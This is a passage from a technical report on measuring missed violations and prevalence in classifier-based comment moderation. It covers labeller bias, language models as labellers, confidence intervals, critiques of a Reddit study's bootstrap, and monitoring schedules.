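Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found the reverse. They showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots they made blue ones rarer for some participants, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier rejected. This happened even when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer or paid them to be consistent. Similarly, when threatening faces became rare, participants began to call more of the other faces threatening. In the study closest to moderation, participants read research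 proposals and decided whether to allow them. When unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. If a labeller's concept of a violation widened in this way, both r and f would rise.

Feedback seems to explain much of the conflict. Caruso and colleagues report that Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed that people became more cautious about a rare category when they learned after each answer whether it was right, and widened the category when they got no feedback. Attempts to reproduce the widening on other tasks have had mixed results. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found only a weak and statistically non-significant effect without feedback. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, point to experiments in which people's idea of an overweight body widened for women but not for men.

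Labellers in a low-score check normally get no feedback, so the greater danger seems to be that their concept of a violation widens and they produce more false positives. They may also miss violations if they expect them to be rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which researchers told students how common cancerous blood cells would be, then had them look for the cells without feedback. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones on average. Telling labellers that the comments all scored low gives them a similar hint, so it is safer not to.

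No published experiment appears to have varied the share of violations shown to people who moderate comments. The nearest test on text is *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments* (Qarout, Checco and Demartini, 2016), in which crowd workers each judged whether 30 documents were relevant to a topic. When only three were relevant and those came last, the workers marked many irrelevant documents as relevant. When half were relevant, the order made no significant difference. This fits the idea that people widen a category when examples of it are rare, but the study used one topic and 20 workers per condition, with no quality control.

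Either effect could have biased the Reddit comparison. About one in ten of the 1,000 base-period comments was a violation, compared with one in 80 in the 2020 sample. If the two sets were read separately, the second reader had much less reason to expect a violation, which could have raised or lowered the count of five.

### Labelling both periods together

An auditor can avoid most of these problems by mixing old and new comments in one batch, in random order and with the dates hidden. Any change in the labeller's standard then affects both periods about equally.

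An annotator's standards can change quickly. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether a figure of speech in research papers was annoying. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for recent papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10% in the second, which the annotator labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. If the first batch had come from the base period and the second from the later one, m would have appeared to nearly double.

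Labellers' accuracy also changes within a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose false-positive rate on mammograms rose from 17% in the early morning to 28% in the late morning. The paper also reports that nine image annotators passed every attention check but became less accurate by more than ten points between the first and second halves of their sessions. Giving each labeller the comments in a different random order spreads such lapses over comments from both periods.

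Hiding the dates only partly works. A labeller can still guess roughly when a comment about lockdowns was written, and a labeller in 2026 may no longer recognise an insult from 2016. The labeller's r can therefore differ between periods even in a mixed batch.

If the old sample is too large to relabel in full, the auditor can relabel every comment originally marked as a violation and a random part of the rest, then weight the results. A random quarter of Park's 400 low-scoring comments would contain only one of the four violations on average. Some labels will change by chance, so the batch should also include repeated comments that the annotators aren't told about. In the antithesis study, one annotator gave the same label both times to 61 of 80 repeated items, and the other did so for 67.

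Moderators' original decisions are a poor substitute for old labels. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reviews two studies in which Reddit moderators judged past comments from their communities. The moderators disagreed with one another on 13% of comments in one study and 23% in the other, and with the original decisions in more than a quarter of cases.

The labelling screen also has to stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), 917 people labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language using different screen layouts and question orders, and these differences affected the models trained on the labels.

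Labellers should see the surrounding conversation, since a reply like "you would know" can be friendly or hostile depending on what came before. In *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022), annotators saw the news outlet's tweet and the full article beside each comment. The crowd workers in the Reddit study saw only the comment, which was also the classifiers' only input, so they were likely to miss some of the same violations. The context shown to labellers has to be available for both periods. Parts of a thread may disappear over time, so it is best to save the thread when drawing the sample.

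### Several labellers and an expert

A common safeguard is to have three people label each comment and accept the majority label. If their mistakes were independent and each labeller had an r of 80% and an f of 0.5%, the majority label would have an r of about 90% and an f below 0.01%.

Labellers' mistakes are not independent when they all tend to misjudge the same comments. In the blood cell experiment, the majority vote of seven students missed more of the rare cancerous cells than a single student did. The typical student was more likely to be wrong than right on those cells, and in that situation adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

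For a low-score sample, it is better to send an expert every comment that at least one labeller marks. If the same three labellers make independent mistakes, the expert would receive about ten of the 400 comments, including nearly every violation. The expert's review takes little time because violations are rare, and it removes most false positives. The expert should also read some comments that all three labellers cleared, without knowing which they are. Otherwise nobody would find out what all three missed, and about four in ten of the comments the expert reads would be violations, which could change the expert's standard.

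Remedies from medicine may not suit this task. In a field experiment with 290 people, Epping and colleagues mixed gold images with feedback into a stream where 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. When half the gold images were cancerous instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. That may be a good trade-off in a hospital, but in a low-score sample with an m of 1%, raising r by ten points adds only 0.1 points to the observed rate, while raising f by one point roughly doubles it.

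### Old rules or current rules

If the platform has changed its rules, the auditor has to decide which version the labellers should apply. Each choice answers a different question:

| Rules applied | What a rise in m means |
|---|---|
| Old rules to both periods | The classifier leaves more of what it was trained to find below the threshold |
| Current rules to both periods | Comments that break today's rules have become more common below the threshold |
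| Each period's own rules | The comments, the rules or both have changed |

Auditors can easily end up with the last option if they keep the old labels and give new labellers the current policy. This works for reporting how many violations of the rules in force at the time went unflagged, but it can't separate the effect of a change in the rules from the effect of a change in the comments.

Labelling the later sample under both the old and new rules can show whether m rose because the platform widened its rule or because people reworded their violations. In the earlier r/videos example, m rose from 1% to 1.7%. If the platform had widened its rule, m in the later sample would still be 1% under the old rules. If people had reworded their violations, it would be 1.7% under both.

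Labellers can record which norm a comment breaks, such as the ban on slurs or on personal attacks, so that the auditor can count violations under the old or the new policy without anyone reading every comment twice. This works when a platform adds or drops a norm, but not when it redefines one, for example by extending a ban on "bigotry" to coded phrases.

The instructions also have to cover conflicts between general and local rules. Park and colleagues note that some subreddits deliberately allow comments that break one of the eight norms, such as vulgar or sexual ones. A labeller who counts these comments as violations will find a higher violation rate than one who excuses them, even if neither misreads any comments.

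Labellers who follow the same written rule may still apply a different standard in a later period if the examples in the guidelines are out of date, as in the Italian study. Adding new examples helps labellers recognise newer forms of abuse, but the auditor then has to relabel the old sample with the new guidelines.

### Language models as labellers

A language model can label far more comments than people can. Pinterest labels a random sample of content every day with a model that takes both text and images as input, and each label costs about 5% as much as one from human review. At that price, an auditor could afford the thousands of labels needed to detect a doubling of m. But more labels reduce only sampling error. A model that wrongly marks 0.5% of harmless comments as violations will keep doing so however many comments it labels.

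Dobi and colleagues use a combination of model and prompt only after it passes a test on a gold set labelled by policy experts. They also compare its results with the majority vote of three human reviewers. Because f matters most for rare violations, they tune the prompt to reduce false positives while keeping recall above a minimum. After launch, people check a random part of each day's sample, and the team retests the model on updated gold sets. Where the provider allows it, they pin the model version so that it cannot change unannounced. They record the policy and prompt versions, and sometimes relabel older content to keep results comparable.

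They published a comparison of labellers on two policy areas. The figures are differences in percentage points from a single trained reviewer who was not a policy expert:

| Labeller | Recall, area A | False-positive rate, area A | Recall, area B | False-positive rate, area B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three human reviews | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
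| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three model calls | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

Three human reviews were better than one on both measures in both areas. The majority vote of three model calls came close to a single reviewer overall but missed more violations in area A. Individual models differed much more. In area A, Gemini's recall was 18 points higher than Claude's, and its false-positive rate was 6 points higher.

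Pinterest keeps the absolute rates confidential, but GPT-5.4's false-positive rate in area A was 2.7 points below the single reviewer's, so the reviewer must have wrongly marked at least 2.7% of the harmless items as violations. At that rate, a low-score sample with an m of 1% would contain more than twice as many false violations as real ones. The reviewer would probably do much better on ordinary comments, because gold sets tend to contain difficult cases.

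An auditor who labels one period with GPT-5.4 and the next with Gemini could therefore create a large false trend. The two models' false-positive rates in area A differed by 6 points. Even a twentieth of that gap on ordinary comments would raise the observed rate by 0.3 points, more than the difference between the Reddit samples. The prompt also matters, since GPT-5.4 given the complete policy document had a recall 10 points higher and a false-positive rate 5 points higher than the configuration in the table. The safest course is to keep the old comments and have the same model label both periods in one run, with the same prompt.

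### Labellers that share the classifier's blind spots

A labeller's r can be much lower in a low-score sample than on violations in general, because the classifier missed every violation in the sample. In the extreme case, an auditor who used the classifier as the labeller, with the same threshold, would find no violations.

Suppose a language model recognises 90% of the violations that the r/videos classifiers flag but only 40% of those they miss, and produces no false positives. In 10,000 comments, it would find 450 of the 500 flagged violations and 30 of the 75 below the threshold. The estimated miss rate would be 30 out of 480, or about 6%, instead of the true 13%. A gold set of flagged comments would not reveal the problem, because the model does well on those.

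Such an overlap could arise if the model and the classifier both lack recent slang, if both see a comment without its thread, or if developers trained the classifier on labels from the same model. Pinterest keeps its labelling model separate from the models that enforce its rules, and uses the enforcement models' scores only to choose the sample. This prevents direct copying, but two separately built systems can still miss the same disguised insult. No published study seems to have measured how often that happens in moderation.

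To measure the overlap, experts can label a random sample of the low-scoring comments that the model cleared. Because violations are rare, this takes many labels: showing that fewer than 0.5% of these comments are violations takes about 600 expert labels with no violation among them. An easier test is to collect violations that scored below the threshold but were found in other ways, such as through user reports or a moderator's search for a new slur, and count how many the model recognises. These comments are not a random sample, so the result cannot serve as r in the Rogan–Gladen formula. But if the model recognises a much smaller share of them than of flagged violations, people rather than the model should label the low-score sample.

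## Putting the result into a prevalence estimate and its interval

An auditor who has labelled a low-score sample has one of the three numbers in the prevalence formula:

π = qp + (1 − q)m

The flagged share q comes from running the classifier, and precision p from labelling flagged comments. Since p and m both come from small samples, prevalence is uncertain too. If the auditor drew the samples independently, the variance of the estimate is approximately

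q² × p(1 − p)/n₁ + (1 − q)² × m(1 − m)/n₂ + (p − m)² × q(1 − q)/N

Here n₁ is the number of labelled flagged comments, n₂ the number of labelled comments below the threshold, and N the number of comments scored to measure q. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% interval.

In a hypothetical example close to the 2020 Reddit study, the classifiers flag 25% of 188,000 scored comments. The auditor labels two samples drawn at random from the whole site, one of 776 flagged comments, of which 20% are violations, and one of 400 comments below the threshold, of which five are violations.

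| Part | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged violations, qp | 5.0% | 0.36 points |
| Missed violations, (1 − q)m | 0.9% | 0.42 points |
| Uncertainty in q | | 0.02 points |
| Prevalence | 5.9% | 0.55 points |

The interval runs from 4.9% to 7.0%. Missed violations are less than a sixth of the total, but they add slightly more uncertainty than the flagged ones. This is because the low-score sample is half as large, and the formula multiplies errors in m by 0.75 but errors in p by only 0.25.

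The symmetric interval is a little too low, because five violations in 400 are compatible with a much higher rate but not with a much lower one. A better interval starts from the Wilson limits for p and m. The auditor takes the distance from each estimate to its upper limit, multiplies it by q or 1 − q, squares the two results, adds them and takes the square root. This gives the distance from the prevalence estimate to its upper limit. The same calculation with the lower limits gives the distance to its lower limit. In the example, the interval becomes 5.1% to 7.4%.

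The same method works for a low-score sample that the auditor divided into score bands. Suppose 280 labels from the far band, which holds 90% of the pool, contain no violations, and 120 from the near band contain eight. The estimate of m is 0.1 × 8/120, or 0.67%. The textbook formula gives an interval from 0.2% to 1.1%, because it treats the far band as certainly free of violations. The Wilson limits allow a far-band rate as high as 1.35% and give an interval for m from 0.3% to 2.0%.

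All these intervals assume correct labels. If the labellers make mistakes, the auditor has to correct p and m first and include the uncertainty of the correction in the interval.

### An interval for the miss rate

The miss rate is harder to pin down than prevalence because it is a ratio of two uncertain numbers, and the missed violations appear in both. It is easier to start with the number of missed violations for each flagged one:

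(1 − q)m / qp = 0.0094 / 0.05 = 0.19

The logarithm of this ratio has a standard error of about

√[(1 − p)/(violations found above the threshold) + (1 − m)/(violations found below it)]

In the example, the standard error of the log ratio is √(0.8/155 + 0.99/5), or 0.45. The 95% limits for the ratio are 0.19 divided by and multiplied by e^(1.96 × 0.45), which is about 2.4. Converting the ratio and its limits back to miss rates gives 16%, with an interval from 7% to 31%.

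Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from having found only five violations below the threshold. Labelling more flagged comments would make the prevalence estimate more precise but would barely improve the precision of the miss rate. If the auditor labelled 1,600 comments below the threshold and found 20 violations, the interval for the miss rate would shrink to 11% to 23%. Grossman and Cormack warn that the margin of error for recall can be several times larger than the sample size implies. A sample of 400 nominally gives a margin of about five points, but here the upper limit is 15 points above the estimate.

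Webber shows how misleading the point estimate can be. In one of his examples, a search returns 2,000 documents, 1,000 of them relevant, and misses 3,000 relevant documents among the 100,000 it leaves behind, so recall is 25%. If reviewers read 100 random documents from each group, estimated recall averages 31%. About one sample in 20 contains no relevant document from the group left behind, and estimated recall is then 100%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own system therefore have an incentive to take small samples, which are less likely to include a miss.

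The method he recommends still works when the count is zero. For each of the two groups, it uses the labels to calculate a probability distribution over the possible numbers of relevant documents. It then draws thousands of pairs of numbers, one from each distribution, calculates recall for each pair and takes the middle 95% of the results. In the Reddit-like example, this gives an interval of about 7% to 29% for the miss rate.

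Some platforms may soon have to publish such figures. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires them to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia argue in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2024) that this should mean precision and recall. If a platform knows exactly how many violations it removed, it can put the upper and lower limits for the missed violations into the formula for recall. If the number removed is also an estimate, Wei, Zufall and Jia recommend a bootstrap.

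Wei and colleagues tried this on personal attacks in six subreddits in December 2022, labelling 400 visible comments in each and assuming that every removed comment was a personal attack. In r/legaladvice, 1.5% of visible comments were attacks (published interval 1.25% to 1.75%), and moderators' recall was 84% (81% to 86%). These intervals are much too narrow. They calculate that getting within 20% of the true rate in r/legaladvice would take about 5,000 labels, yet their interval from 400 labels extends only 17% either side of the estimate. Scaling up from their calculation gives an interval for recall of about 76% to 93%. The intervals for the other subreddits appear to be too narrow by a similar factor, about 3.5.

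### The Reddit bootstrap, step by step

Park and colleagues used a bootstrap for their prevalence intervals. A bootstrap imitates repeated sampling by drawing new samples with replacement from the data already collected, so some items appear several times in a sample and others not at all. The spread of the prevalence estimates across these samples indicates how much the estimate would vary if someone repeated the whole study.

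They first drew 5,000 surviving comments at random from each of the 97 subreddits and scored them. For 2020 they drew up to 2,000 from each. They then repeated the following steps 1,000 times for each period:

1. Resample the scored comments in each subreddit, which gives a slightly different flagged share each time.
2. Resample the subreddit's 32 labelled flagged comments (eight for 2020), which gives its precision.
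3. Resample 1,000 labelled comments from below the threshold, which gives a single m for all subreddits.
4. Simulate every comment posted in the period. Each one is a copy of a scored comment, and becomes a violation with probability p if it was flagged and m if it was not.
5. Divide the number of simulated violations by the number of comments.

One round of step 4 simulated 5,296,900 comments for r/videos and about 253 million for all of 2016–2017. With so many comments, the simulation adds almost no random variation, so calculating qp + (1 − q)m for each subreddit and averaging the results, weighted by volume, would give nearly the same answer with much less computation.

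The median of the 1,000 results was the estimate, and the middle 95% formed the interval. Prevalence among surviving comments was 6.25% in 2016–2017, with an interval from 5.36% to 7.13%, and 4.28% in December 2020, with an interval from 2.50% to 6.26%. (The paper's introduction gives slightly higher figures, 6.39% and 4.44%, and does not explain the difference.)

The 2020 interval is much wider than the one in the worked example, although both have 776 flagged labels. The example assumed a random sample from the whole site, while Park and colleagues labelled eight flagged comments in every subreddit, whatever its size, and then weighted the subreddits by volume. This weighting reduces precision, as it does with a low-score sample. If the classifiers flagged a quarter of comments, the 776 labels were about as informative as 100 flagged comments drawn at random from the whole site.

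Eight labels are also very few for any one subreddit. If one of the eight is a violation, about a third of the resamples will contain none, and in those resamples the estimate for that subreddit drops to the contribution of m alone. This probably explains why the 2020 interval for r/videos, 0.59% to 9.14%, starts so low.

Labelling a plain random sample would have worked well at a prevalence of 4% to 6%, and it would not have needed an estimate of m. Park and colleagues used classifiers because they thought that labelling such a sample was not tractable when violations are so rare. For 2016–2017, they labelled 3,104 flagged comments. A random sample of the same size would have given an interval from about 5.4% to 7.1%, almost the same as theirs. For 2020, a random sample of 776 comments would have given an interval from about 2.9% to 5.7%, which is narrower than theirs.

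Wu and Resnick take a similar view, that a classifier is of limited use to someone who needs only a single prevalence estimate. It can still reduce the number of labels needed. In the worked example, the auditor used 1,176 labels, and a plain random sample would need about 1,850 to give an equally precise estimate. Labelling flagged comments also found more violations, which Park and colleagues needed to compare the eight norms. Their 3,104 flagged comments contained roughly 600 violations, compared with about 200 in a plain random sample of the same size.

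### What the bootstrap leaves out

A bootstrap resamples only the original comments, so if all 400 comments in a low-score sample are harmless, every resample will contain only harmless comments. The estimate of m will be zero each time, and its interval will have zero width, although the true rate could be as high as 0.9%. In the worked example, a rate of 0.9% would add about 0.7 percentage points to prevalence.

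The problem is milder when the sample contains a few violations. With five in 400, the bootstrap interval for m runs from about 0.25% to 2.5%, and the exact interval from 0.4% to 2.9%. An auditor can keep the rest of the bootstrap but, in each round, draw m from the kind of distribution Webber recommends instead of resampling it.

Many subreddits must have had no violations among their eight flagged labels in 2020, so the bootstrap treated their precision as exactly zero. This matters less than it seems, because a bootstrap from eight labels understates the variance of a proportion by only one eighth on average, and the errors in individual subreddits partly even out across the 97. An error in m does not even out this way, because there is only one m.

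Park and colleagues do not make clear which labels they used to calculate m for 2020. They describe resampling the 1,000 comments from the base period and then call the 2020 process "identical", which suggests that they used the old labels for both periods. But elsewhere, just after describing both samples, they write that "these false negative rates are accounted for" in the intervals, which suggests that they used the new labels for 2020. The description of their code release lists no bootstrap program, so it doesn't resolve the ambiguity. The choice makes little difference to the estimate itself. If a quarter of comments were flagged, using 1.25% instead of 1% for m would raise the 2020 prevalence from 4.28% to about 4.5%.

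The published intervals also seem to include less uncertainty about m than the described method should produce. The estimate for r/AskHistorians, 0.90%, comes almost entirely from m. Resampling ten violations in 1,000 comments should make m vary between about 0.4% and 1.7%, so the interval should run from about 0.4% to 1.5%. The published interval runs from 0.73% to 1.12%, about a third as wide. If the base-period sample actually had four violations in 400 comments, the expected interval would be even wider.

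A second sign comes from a test in which Park and colleagues halved the number of flagged labels. The overall interval widened by about 45% in both periods, from 1.77 to 2.58 points for 2016–2017 and from 3.76 to 5.43 points for 2020. Halving a sample should widen an interval by 41% if all the uncertainty comes from that sample, and by less if some of it comes from elsewhere. If resampling 1,000 comments for m had contributed as described, the interval for 2016–2017 should have widened by only about 31%. A single test like this could differ from the expected value by chance, but its result agrees with the one from r/AskHistorians.

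Including the missing uncertainty would not change the 2016–2017 result much. The interval would run from about 5.1% to 7.4% if m came from 400 labels, and from about 5.3% to 7.2% if it came from 1,000.

Park and colleagues halved the labels per subreddit from 32 to 16 and drew two conclusions that do not follow. They wrote that the wider intervals confirmed that the bootstrap was not overconfident, but an interval can widen when labels are removed and still be too narrow. They also wrote that using more than 32 labels per subreddit would not make the interval substantially narrower, but the interval was 31% narrower with 32 labels than with 16, and going to 64 should make it almost 30% narrower again.

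### Whether prevalence really fell

A rise in missed violations could explain all or part of the fall from 6.25% to 4.28%. The table shows how large the rise in m would have to be, assuming that the published 2020 estimate used an m of 1% and that a quarter of comments were flagged.

| True m in 2020 | Prevalence in 2020 | Fall since 2016–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.3% | 2.0 points |
| 1.25% (observed in the re-check) | 4.5% | 1.8 points |
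| 2.9% (upper limit of the re-check) | 5.7% | 0.5 points |
| 3.6% | 6.25% | None |

The fall would disappear entirely only if m had reached about 3.6%, which is above the re-check's upper limit. So the 400 labels from 2020 provide some evidence that the fall was not caused only by a failing classifier. But at the upper limit, nearly three quarters of the fall would disappear.

Sampling error in the other numbers makes the fall less certain. The published intervals imply standard errors of about 0.45 points for the first period and 0.96 for the second, so the difference of 1.97 points has a standard error of 1.06 and a 95% interval of about −0.1 to 4.0 points. A fall is likely, but this interval narrowly includes zero. If the published intervals leave out most of the uncertainty in m, it should be wider, from about −0.4 to 4.3 points.

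The published intervals imply a p-value of about .06, which is much weaker evidence of a difference than the p < .001 that Park and colleagues report from a permutation test. A permutation test repeatedly shuffles the values between the two periods and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. Park and colleagues do not say which values they shuffled. If they shuffled the 1,000 bootstrap results from each period, that would explain the discrepancy. Those results are simulations based on the same few thousand labels, not independent observations, and with enough of them almost any difference would look significant.

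Using the same m in both periods would also understate the uncertainty in the difference in prevalence, because any error in m would nearly cancel in the subtraction, as if the auditor knew that m had not changed.

### What other methods assume

Other ways of estimating prevalence differ mainly in whether they need new labels from the later period and, if they don't, in what must be true for their estimates to be correct.

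| Method | Labels from the later period | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-error threshold | None | False positives and misses stay equal in number |
| Extrapolation | None | The calibration curve, or the score distribution within each class, stays the same |
| Separate samples above and below the threshold | Both samples | Both samples are random |
| Prediction-powered inference | One random sample | The sample represents the later period |
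| Score-weighted sampling | One weighted sample | Every item has a known chance of selection above zero |

All five also depend on accurate labels.

**Equal-error threshold.** *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2017) estimated the prevalence of personal attacks on Wikipedia's discussion pages. It used the threshold at which the classifier made as many false positives as misses, so the errors cancel out and the flagged share equals the prevalence. Precision and recall were both 63%, and the classifier flagged 0.34% of harmless comments. The estimated prevalence of attacks in 2015 was 0.8%.

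Wulczyn and colleagues chose a threshold on one set of labelled comments and tested it on another, where the share of comments flagged fell within the 95% interval from human labels. They also compared the flagged share with the human-label estimate by year. But they had split the comments at random, so the classifier was trained on comments from the same years it was tested on, and the comparison doesn't show how well the threshold would work on later comments.

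The errors stop cancelling when prevalence changes, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. If attacks doubled from 0.9% of comments to 1.8%, the classifier would flag 63% of the attacks and 0.34% of the other comments, or about 1.5% of all comments. If attacks halved to 0.45%, it would flag about 0.6%. The change this method estimates is therefore only about five eighths of the real change.

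Wu and Resnick used labels from August 2021 and scores from Perspective API to estimate the share of toxic comments on news stories on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube for every week of 2022. They calculated each week's figure twice, once assuming a stable calibration curve and once assuming stable score distributions within each class.

The intervals from sampling error were fairly narrow, and the choice between the two assumptions changed the estimates far more than sampling error did. Toward the end of the year, it even changed the order of the platforms. Twitter had more toxic comments than Reddit if the curve was assumed to be stable, but fewer if the distributions were.

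The May 2022 change to Perspective API happened to provide a test of the two assumptions. Wu and Resnick had scored the same labelled comments with both versions and fitted a calibration curve to each. The estimates that assumed stable distributions dropped sharply when the new version arrived, while those that assumed a stable curve hardly moved. Toxicity is unlikely to have undergone a sudden, lasting fall that same week, so they took this as some evidence for the stable curve. For a more direct test, they suggest labelling a second sample from a later period and checking which has stayed the same, the distributions or the curve.

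They also advise against reducing scores to flagged and not flagged. This advice matters when an auditor reuses p and m from an earlier period, because both depend on the mix of scores. It doesn't apply to new random samples from both sides of the threshold, which reflect the later period's mix.

**Prediction-powered inference.** This method combines a small labelled sample with a classifier's predictions for a much larger number of unlabelled items. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that its intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. In the form given by *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is

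λ × (average prediction for the unlabelled items) + average of (label − λ × prediction) for the labelled items

The second part measures the classifier's errors on the labelled sample and removes them from the first. The number λ sets how much weight the predictions get. If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the labels. For any λ chosen in advance, the estimate is unbiased, even if the predictions are biased.

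The Reddit formula is closely related. Let the prediction be 1 for a flagged comment and 0 for any other, and let λ be p − m. The second part of the estimate then works out to m, and the whole to

(p − m)q + m = qp + (1 − q)m

A poorly chosen λ can make the interval wider than if the classifier were ignored. In the worked example, a λ of 1 would take every flag at face value, although four out of five are wrong. With one random labelled sample, the interval would then be about 1.8 times as wide as one from the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this weakness of the original method by choosing λ from the data. The best value in the example is p − m, or about 0.19, which reduces the variance by only 12% compared with using the labels alone, because the Reddit classifiers are not very accurate.

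The guarantee holds only if the labelled comments represent the period the estimate covers, so labels from 2016–2017 could not correct the classifiers' errors in 2020.

**Score-weighted sampling.** Pinterest's system has no threshold at all. Dobi and colleagues estimate what share of views goes to violating content, so an image seen a thousand times counts a thousand times as much as an image seen once. Each day the system draws a sample in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to

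views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant ensures that even the lowest-scoring items can be drawn. Each sampled item is weighted by its views divided by its chance of selection, so an item that was twice as likely to be drawn because of its score counts half as much. The estimate is the weighted share of violations. A wrong score changes which items get labelled but does not bias the estimate.

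Prevalence by views can differ from prevalence by comments. On Reddit in 2020, violating comments averaged 6 net upvotes, compared with 12 for all comments. Comments with fewer upvotes tend to appear lower on the page, so prevalence by views was probably somewhat lower than the 4.28% prevalence by comments.

Weighting the sample by score makes rare violations easier to study. In Pinterest's daily runs, samples weighted by both score and views contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. In a simulation with 300,000 items, about 0.5% of them violations, and 10,000 draws a day, adding the score to the sampling weights narrowed the interval by 46%. But using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few items with very low chances of selection received enormous weights in the estimate.

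Dobi and colleagues then made the scores worse to imitate drift, while leaving the labels and views as they were:

| Drift in the scores | Bias, relative to true prevalence | Width of interval | Violations in sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2% | 1.00 | 1.9% |
| Moderate | 0.0% | 1.27 | 1.2% |
| Severe | +0.2% | 1.63 | 0.8% |

Severe drift widened the interval by 63% but caused almost no bias. This is an advantage over extrapolation, where drift can move the estimate far without widening the interval. When Pinterest replaces the model that produces the scores, it calculates prevalence with both the old and the new scores. The two estimates should agree within their intervals.

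Even under the severe drift in the simulation, violations still scored 0.5 on average, compared with about 0.3 for harmless items. A new kind of abuse that the model fails to detect might score close to zero. Suppose it accounts for 0.1% of all views and its items score 0.01, when the average score across views is 0.2. A sample of 10,000 would contain half an item of this kind on average. On about three days in five it would contain none, and the estimate would be 0.1 percentage points too low. On most other days it would contain one, which would add 0.2 points to the estimate.

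The average estimate over many days would be right, but on days when the sample contained no such item, neither the estimate nor its interval would reflect the new abuse. A sample weighted only by views would contain about ten such items a day. An auditor who uses score-weighted sampling can therefore set aside some of the labels for a sample that ignores the scores.

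## Repeating the check and acting on it

A low-score check describes only the weeks the auditor sampled, so an operator has to repeat it for as long as the classifier is in use. For example, a good result for the German newspaper in January 2020 would have been out of date by March.

### When to check again

With 4,800 labels a year, an auditor can label 400 comments a month or 1,200 a quarter. Monthly samples reveal a large change sooner, but the larger quarterly samples can reveal a smaller change. The auditor can also pool the latest three monthly samples, but the pooled rate responds slowly. If m jumps from 1% to 3% this month, the three-month average rises only to 1.7%.

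Drawing about 13 comments a day takes about as much labeling as drawing 400 once a month, and it avoids a month's delay before the next draw when a change happens just after one. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, proves that a monitor that uses only past labels to choose when to label can't avoid the delay between a change and the next draw, which adds to the time needed to collect evidence.

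Some events justify an extra check, such as a new rule, a new version of the classifier, a topic that suddenly dominates discussion, or a jump in user reports about unflagged comments. It is best to list these events in advance and reserve some labeling capacity for them. Extra checks sample unusual weeks, so their results shouldn't go into the yearly average as if they came from ordinary weeks.

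### Signals that need no labels

Between checks, an operator can track the flagged share, the distribution of scores and the frequency of words that were rare or absent in the training data. These measures take almost no effort to track and are good for finding faults, such as a provider's update or a bug that cuts off long comments.

Significance tests on such signals help little because the samples are so large. With a million comments a week, a change in the flagged share from 25% to 25.2% is statistically significant, though ordinary variation in topics could easily cause it. An alarm limit based on how much the share has varied in past weeks works better.

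All of these signals can stay flat while the classifiers miss more violations. Suppose that in the r/videos example, people replace 100 of the 500 flagged violations with insults built from ordinary words, like those in the Italian lexicon HALTT, and the classifiers score the new versions below the threshold. In the same month, a popular political video attracts 100 harmless comments that the classifiers flag.

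| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share (q) | 25% | 25% |
| Precision (p) | 20% | 16% |
| Below-threshold violation rate (m) | 1% | 2.3% |
| Miss rate | 13% | 30% |

If the two groups of comments trade scores, the overall score distribution stays the same. The insults use no new words, so a vocabulary count doesn't reveal them either. Moderators who review flagged comments might notice the fall in precision, but precision doesn't always fall. It stayed the same in the earlier example of a wider rule.

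The signals can also change when nothing is wrong. Cao took an income-prediction model trained on Californian data and tested it on people from other places. The average inputs shifted by similar amounts in Washington, DC, and South Dakota, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

Cao's method labels more items when the inputs change, but bases alarms only on the labels. When harmful changes also shifted the inputs, it raised an alarm 3 to 20 times sooner than the best of three methods that ignored inputs. It did badly when the error rate rose but the inputs stayed the same. In the hardest test, with about one label per 500 items, it raised no alarm within 200,000 items in any of 500 runs. A method that relied on past labels failed in only two runs, and a hybrid of the two methods failed in 49.

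In Washington, where the shift was harmless, the input-triggered method used more than 99% of all labels. An auditor who uses such triggers should therefore limit how many labels the triggers can use, and should also continue the scheduled sampling.

### Twelve tests a year

Suppose an operator wants to keep m at or below 1%. The auditor labels 400 comments a month and raises an alarm if at least eight are violations. If m is exactly 1%, that happens by chance in about 5% of months. Over twelve independent months, the chance of at least one false alarm is

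1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the twelve tests. Each test then uses a significance level of 0.4%, so an alarm requires 11 violations instead of eight. The correction also delays the detection of a real increase. If m doubles to 2%, the chance of an alarm in any one month is 18% with the correction and 55% without it, so the average wait for an alarm is between five and six months instead of about two.

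Comparing every month with the same base-period sample can produce runs of false alarms. If that sample happened to contain too few violations, all twelve comparisons will tend to show a rise, so a second alarm only weakly confirms the first.

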